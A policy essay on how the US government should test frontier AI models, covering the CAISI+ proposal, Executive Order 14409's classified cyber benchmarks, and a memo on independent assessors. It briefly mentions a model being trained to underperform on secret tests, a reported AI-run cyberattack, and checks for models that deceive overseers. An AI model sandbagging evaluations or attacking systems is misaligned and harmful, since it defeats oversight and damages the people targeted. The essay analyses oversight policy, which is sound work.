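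The fellow wanted 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing cluster. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so CAISI+ would have to run the model on its own machines. The fellow used other researchers' estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it; for comparison, Meta used 16,000 processors to train one of its large models. The estimate of 128 to 512 may become too low, because testing a model that works on a task for hours takes much more computing than asking it a few questions, and evaluators would probably want to run many such tests at once.

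CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The fellow proposed that the White House study whether the government needed new legal powers to demand incident reports, gain access to models or oversee large computing facilities, and then report to Congress, before any such powers were requested. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds two smaller requests: a guaranteed minimum for CAISI within existing funds, and an exemption from freedom of information law for companies' sensitive commercial information.

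### Is CAISI+ a good idea?

The annual running cost is about 7 to 15 times CAISI's $10 million. Others have since proposed similar amounts. The Institute for Progress asked for at least $84 million a year, and the draft bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. These proposals suggest that the fellow's range was reasonable, but they are not independent confirmation, because people who work on this subject read each other's proposals.

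I would worry more about where the first money comes from.

The fellow suggested finding some of the money for CAISI+ by "reprogramming", or moving funds from other programmes. A year of CAISI+ would cost 8–18% of what Congress gave all of NIST's laboratories in fiscal 2025. Without a new appropriation, that money could come out of NIST's other research.

Hiring might be harder than funding. The running cost is roughly $0.8–1 million per technical employee, which also has to cover computing, security and support staff. That could pay for good salaries, but federal pay rules would probably limit them before the budget did. The fellow proposed faster hiring procedures, senior pay scales and retention bonuses, but said only that these "may help". The February scare can't have made recruitment easier, and Axios noted that scientists the government fires may not want to come back. Another memo,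 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, instead proposed a new research centre under contract to the Commerce Department, on the grounds that no existing federal body had enough flexibility, scale and technical depth.

Model theft is the most serious technical objection. If several companies gave CAISI+ their weights, a foreign intelligence service could steal them all from one place. The fellow recognised this and wanted a facility that was cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by the most capable states. The memo cites researchers who think no existing data centre or AI laboratory is that secure and that reaching this level requires new research. Yet its schedule has construction starting 12 to 18 months into the project and full capacity from 18 months onwards, which looks far too fast. The fellow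 conceded that without a secure facility CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights and its evaluations would be severely limited. In the meantime, evaluators could test models on the companies' own computers, which would avoid making another copy of the weights but leave the evaluators more dependent on the companies.

Combining standards work and emergency response in one office is also questionable. NIST develops standards slowly, by consulting companies that cooperate because it can't punish them. A company might share less with an office that could report it to the President the same day, and still less if the office later gained the power to demand documents. But the people who test models are likely to understand a sudden danger best, and a separate emergency office would need many of the same scarce experts. The fellow's plan for separate evaluation, emergency and research divisions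 would only partly reduce the conflict, since all three would report to the same director. A direct line from the director to the White House seems well worth having. The power to call meetings of the NSC's senior committees is harder to justify, because the national security adviser could call them after hearing the director's warning.

Congress has not funded the plan, and CAISI's budget has not grown. According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte said this showed how urgent CAISI's work is.

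### FAS's verdict on the Action Plan

The White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, two White House officials and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the 23-page document. The following week the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published its assessment, which was fairly positive about the technical parts. FAS welcomed the support for research on how AI systems work internally and for better ways to evaluate them. It also praised the recommendations on biological and cyber risks and the role they gave CAISI in responding to those risks.

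FAS said its earlier publications could help the government carry out the plan, and mentioned work on how CAISI could "play a greater role in advancing AI reliability and security", which seems to refer to the CAISI+ memo. FAS was thus recommending the memo as a source of ideas, but did not endorse the budget or the emergency powers.

FAS's main objection concerning NIST was to changes in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change. FAS replied that bias in AI is measurable and can harm people in healthcare, housing and hiring, including people in rural areas. A hospital AI system that misses a disease more often in one group of patients than in another is less accurate for that group, whatever one thinks of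 diversity policy. Developers could still test for this after the change, but they could more easily overlook it if the guide no longer mentioned it.

FAS's argument about climate was weaker. FAS was right that large AI systems use a lot of resources and that planners need to measure that use. But it claimed that removing climate from the framework would "restrict AI adoption", without explaining how deleting a reference from a voluntary guide would do so.

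FAS also warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines", and that deep cuts across the government conflicted with the administration's ambitions. The administration had, for example, given CAISI more to do while asking Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. A House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. Congress eventually gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, but none of the increase went to CAISI.

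## Who should test frontier models for the government, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company limited the model's release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The government was poorly prepared. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). On 2 June President Trump signed an order meant to give the government earlier access to such models. He left the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting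 role.

### Executive Order 14409

The order, EO 14409, gave three departments 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. They are the Treasury, Homeland Security (acting through CISA) and the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War (acting through NSA). They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The real tasks and threshold are secret, but the benchmark might, for example, be 100 programs with hidden flaws, and the threshold might be breaking into 60 of them.

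The departments must consult NIST, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the benchmarks and the threshold. The NSA director then decides which models are covered. IAPS's list of officials the director should consult about that decision does not include NIST.

Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government to check whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", who also get early access. A power company might use that access to find flaws in its control software before criminals get a model that can do the same. The government and the developers choose the partners together, but the order doesn't define who qualifies.

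Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer can therefore refuse the review and still release its model, though Congress could make the review compulsory. Even so, CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the order as a shift by the administration towards federal oversight of AI.

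Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety rules, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts or outside experts can eventually review. There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold, but this doesn't justify hiding everything. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests adding a public screen based on computing power or capability, much as export controls on hardware use published measures such as processor speed. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without seeing the test.

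### CAISI's position in 2026

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, according to IFP. Two-thirds came from its appropriation, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The table compares this budget with what others have proposed.

| Source of the figure | Millions of dollars a year | What it is |
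|---|---|---|
| IFP | 15 | CAISI's funds in fiscal 2026 |
| Roll Call | 20 | Ceiling in the House committee's bill, 2027–2032 |
| IFP | 27 | White House request for 2027 |
| IFP | 26 | Estimated cost of a minimal CAISI |
| IFP | 84 | Estimated cost of all its tasks under the AI Action Plan |

The White House request would almost double CAISI's funds, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos. The minimal version of CAISI that IFP describes could run basic evaluations and write some standards, but it would have little capacity to work with companies or foreign governments.

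ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called CAISI "tiny". IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for around 40 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing. Hiring them would also be hard because federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

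CAISI still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced its bill. The bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Jay Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. His broader draft with Lori Trahan would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The draft includes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and would override state laws for three years.

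Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The proposals below use the older name, CAISI.

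Neither Correa nor FAS appears to have made a public request about CAISI's funding or authorization in 2026, though FAS had signed letters in 2024 and 2025. When it announced its new fellows, FAS called for credible ways to evaluate frontier systems and more government capacity to oversee them, but didn't name an agency. The detailed proposals of 2026 came from individual authors.

### A separate assessor for NSA's test

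On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. Liu mainly objected that the order has NSA both help set the test and judge which models have crossed the threshold, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If NSA designates a harmless model, the developer loses time and the government wastes effort. If it misses a dangerous one, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards.

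Liu also worried that developers would choose not to participate. They can't see the benchmarks or check that NSA applies them equally to every company, and they might decide that a good relationship with the government isn't worth the trouble. The government might then never see the models that concern it most.

Liu proposed giving the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are nonprofit or university-run bodies that work for the government under long-term agreements. The memo names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Federation of American Scientists sets out five steps:

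1. The departments named in the order, including Defense through NSA, develop the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the job to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives that centre access.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs. It might check whether the model can find and exploit security flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get round them.
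4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report on methods, results and limitations. For each standard, the report states whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The director of NSA uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

This plan would still involve NSA in both of the roles that Liu objected to, with an outside tester between them. The tester would still be useful, because a director who ignored a result would be doing so against a written record. But the record would be classified, and Liu didn't propose sending it to anyone outside the executive branch. Giving Congress's intelligence committees a copy would make the director's decision easier to challenge.

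Liu used FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, as a model. Outside assessors test a cloud service and write a report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk. This is a good precedent for separating the testing from the decision, but FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so a cloud company can prepare for the assessment and dispute a result it thinks is wrong. An AI developer could do much less of either under a classified benchmark, even with an excellent assessor.

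### What the assessments would cost

Liu suggested budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, or running a smaller one-year pilot if the money wasn't available. The centres would start with 15–30 evaluations a year. At the later running cost, each evaluation would cost between about $0.7 million (30 evaluations for $20 million) and $3.3 million (15 for $50 million), far less than companies spend to train a frontier model.

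The Defense Department budgets the centres' work in staff-years, each being one person's technical work for a year. Liu estimated that the programme would need 38–58:

- 20–30 to evaluate the models
- 12–18 to build secure computing facilities
- 6–10 to write and deliver the reports

Congress limits the department to 6,053 staff-years across all such centres, so the programme would take 0.6–1% of the total. That is a small share, but the limit doesn't show how many staff-years are unassigned. If none are, testing AI models would displace other defence research.

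The evaluators would have between two-thirds of a staff-year and two staff-years for each model. Doing that work in 30 days would take roughly 8 to 24 people working full time. A team of that size could probably do a serious cyber evaluation if it had the tools ready beforehand. Liu called the staffing estimate "very general and hypothetical", and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Developers also tend to release models close together, so the centres might need several teams one month and none the next.

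### Why not CAISI?

Liu gave two reasons for not using CAISI. It has too little money and too few staff to test enough models within 30 days, and it isn't one of the national security agencies to which the order gave authority.

The first reason is weak, because Liu's plan needs new money too. Its running cost alone would exceed CAISI's 2026 budget, and $26 million of the new money would pay for IFP's minimal CAISI. IFP estimated that a fully funded centre could monitor AI progress and run its evaluations for $13.7 million a year, excluding computing and support staff. That sum would cover biological and other risks as well as hacking. Secure facilities for classified tests would cost extra, and the FFRDCs already have some. Still, if Congress or the administration can find $20 million a year for testing, CAISI's present budget is not a strong reason to give the money to someone else.

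The 30-day limit may also be less strict than Liu assumed. According to IAPS, it applies to the government's access to models that are already covered. The test of whether a model is covered is a separate part of the framework.

Liu's second reason is better. Staff need clearances to work with classified benchmarks, and NSA may not want to share its knowledge of hacking with an office whose main job is to work openly with companies. FFRDCs already do classified work for the agencies involved. Using them would be much faster than building that capacity at CAISI, and the government needs to test models now.

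The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 CAISI+ memo proposed instead to address the same shortage of capacity by enlarging the centre and connecting it directly to the White House. That would be slower and more expensive, but the government would keep the expertise and could use it to test for more than hacking. An FFRDC testing only against the order's cyber benchmarks would have no reason to check whether a model deceives its overseers or can help someone make a biological weapon.

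Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory vetting and calls CAISI "an obvious choice" to decide whether a model is safe to release. But after November's news that its staff report informally to the White House and that it no longer publishes its research, CAISI is less attractive as an independent judge than it was a year earlier. For now, it might be sensible for the FFRDCs to run the classified cyber tests and for CAISI to get the money to test for everything else.

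### Are the assessors independent?

The FFRDCs would be well protected from AI companies' influence. Their agreements restrict outside work and their money comes from federal sponsors, so a developer couldn't promise a centre more business in return for a favourable result.

These centres are less independent of NSA. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would assign the work, pay for it and receive the reports. Liu also chose these centres partly because they already do classified work under the agencies named in the order, including NSA. A centre that kept contradicting the director could reasonably fear losing future work, especially if NSA itself were its sponsor.

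Liu replied that the conflict of interest would be smaller because the evidence would come from outside the office making the decision, and the centres wouldn't gain from influencing that decision. Liu conceded that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but thought them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. Congress's audit office had raised problems such as weak oversight and contracts awarded without competition, but Liu answered that these do little to reduce the centres' technical ability.

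This is a fair defence of the proposal as an improvement, but it doesn't show that the centres would be independent. Technical ability doesn't protect an assessor from pressure. An additional safeguard, which would take little extra work, would be to have two centres test a few of the same models without seeing each other's results. If one found a model dangerous and the other didn't, the department would know that something was wrong with the tests or with one of the centres.

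Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse for private auditors in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which the Federation of American Scientists published on 28 September 2026. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund the system with fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits so that developers couldn't choose their own.

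### Who counts as a trusted partner

Liu's other proposal would give NIST a larger role. The agency would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting NSA and CISA and taking public comments. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without criteria the government might give it to well-connected companies.

CISA had this problem in 2021, when it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group for sharing work on cyber threats, without publishing clear conditions for joining. The first members were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. CISA's advisory committee later told it to make the requirements clearer.

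Under Liu's draft criteria, a partner would need a record of contributing to critical infrastructure and a specific use for the model. It would have to protect its access and log how it used the model. The commercial advantage it gained should match the public benefit. A company could have a business relationship with the developer, but couldn't be chosen because of it. Each partner's eligibility would be reviewed periodically. Liu estimated that writing the criteria would take five to ten staff and cost $2.5 million, and that maintaining them would cost under $1 million a year.

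This is the stronger of Liu's two proposals. It is inexpensive, and NIST normally writes public criteria after consulting industry. But the criteria need work. Nobody has a good way to measure whether a company's advantage "matches" a public benefit, so officials would still have a lot of discretion.

The security requirement could also exclude organisations that most need help. A small water company may have many flaws in its systems and nobody to guard access to a dangerous model. Liu recognised that each extra user adds to the risk of a leak, but didn't explain how such a company could qualify. A trusted security firm could run the model on the company's behalf.

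Liu wanted NIST to publish the criteria before the government chose any partners, but the order's 60-day deadline had already passed at the start of August, more than two months before the memo came out.

### From voluntary rules to binding ones

Both of Liu's proposals would leave the review voluntary. In an earlier essay, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, which FAS published on 3 September, Liu (2026) argued that voluntary rules are a good start for a fast-moving technology but that the government should plan from the beginning to make them binding. The essay compares one voluntary framework that became binding with one that didn't.

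The success was NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks published in 2014. Federal agencies already had officials responsible for security and yearly audits by inspectors. In 2016 the White House budget office and Homeland Security reorganised those audits around the framework's five main functions. A year later an executive order required agencies to use the framework and report on their risks within 90 days. Agencies that did badly could have their technology budgets cut. The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. States including Ohio and Utah also gave firms a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they followed the framework or similar standards.

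The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights failed. It began in 2012 as a voluntary code with seven principles, and in 2015 the administration drafted a law to make them enforceable. Industry called the draft a burden on innovation, consumer groups complained that it had loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no member of Congress introduced it.

Liu attributed the difference to what the government controlled. It could withhold money from its own agencies and set conditions for its contractors, but it didn't fund Google's technology budget and wasn't Facebook's customer. Liu thought AI was closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI and companies value its contracts for reputation as well as revenue.

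The comparison works for AI that the government buys, because an agency could easily refuse to use a model that hasn't been through the review. It works less well for the models that a company releases to everyone else, which are the main concern of EO 14409. A developer could submit the model it sells to the government and skip the review for a more dangerous one. The Cybersecurity Framework has the same gap. Liu acknowledged that it is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure.

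The government could close some of this gap by refusing to buy anything from a developer that withholds any frontier model from review. This would be a powerful incentive for companies with large federal contracts, but it would not affect developers with no federal business, including most foreign ones, and a company might give up its contracts if a release were valuable enough. States could add another incentive by giving developers that complete the review some protection from lawsuits, modeled on their data breach laws. Developers could still forgo that protection and skip the review, so covering every frontier model sold in the United States would require an act of Congress. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could provide a foundation for such oversight, a possibility that some of the order's critics fear.
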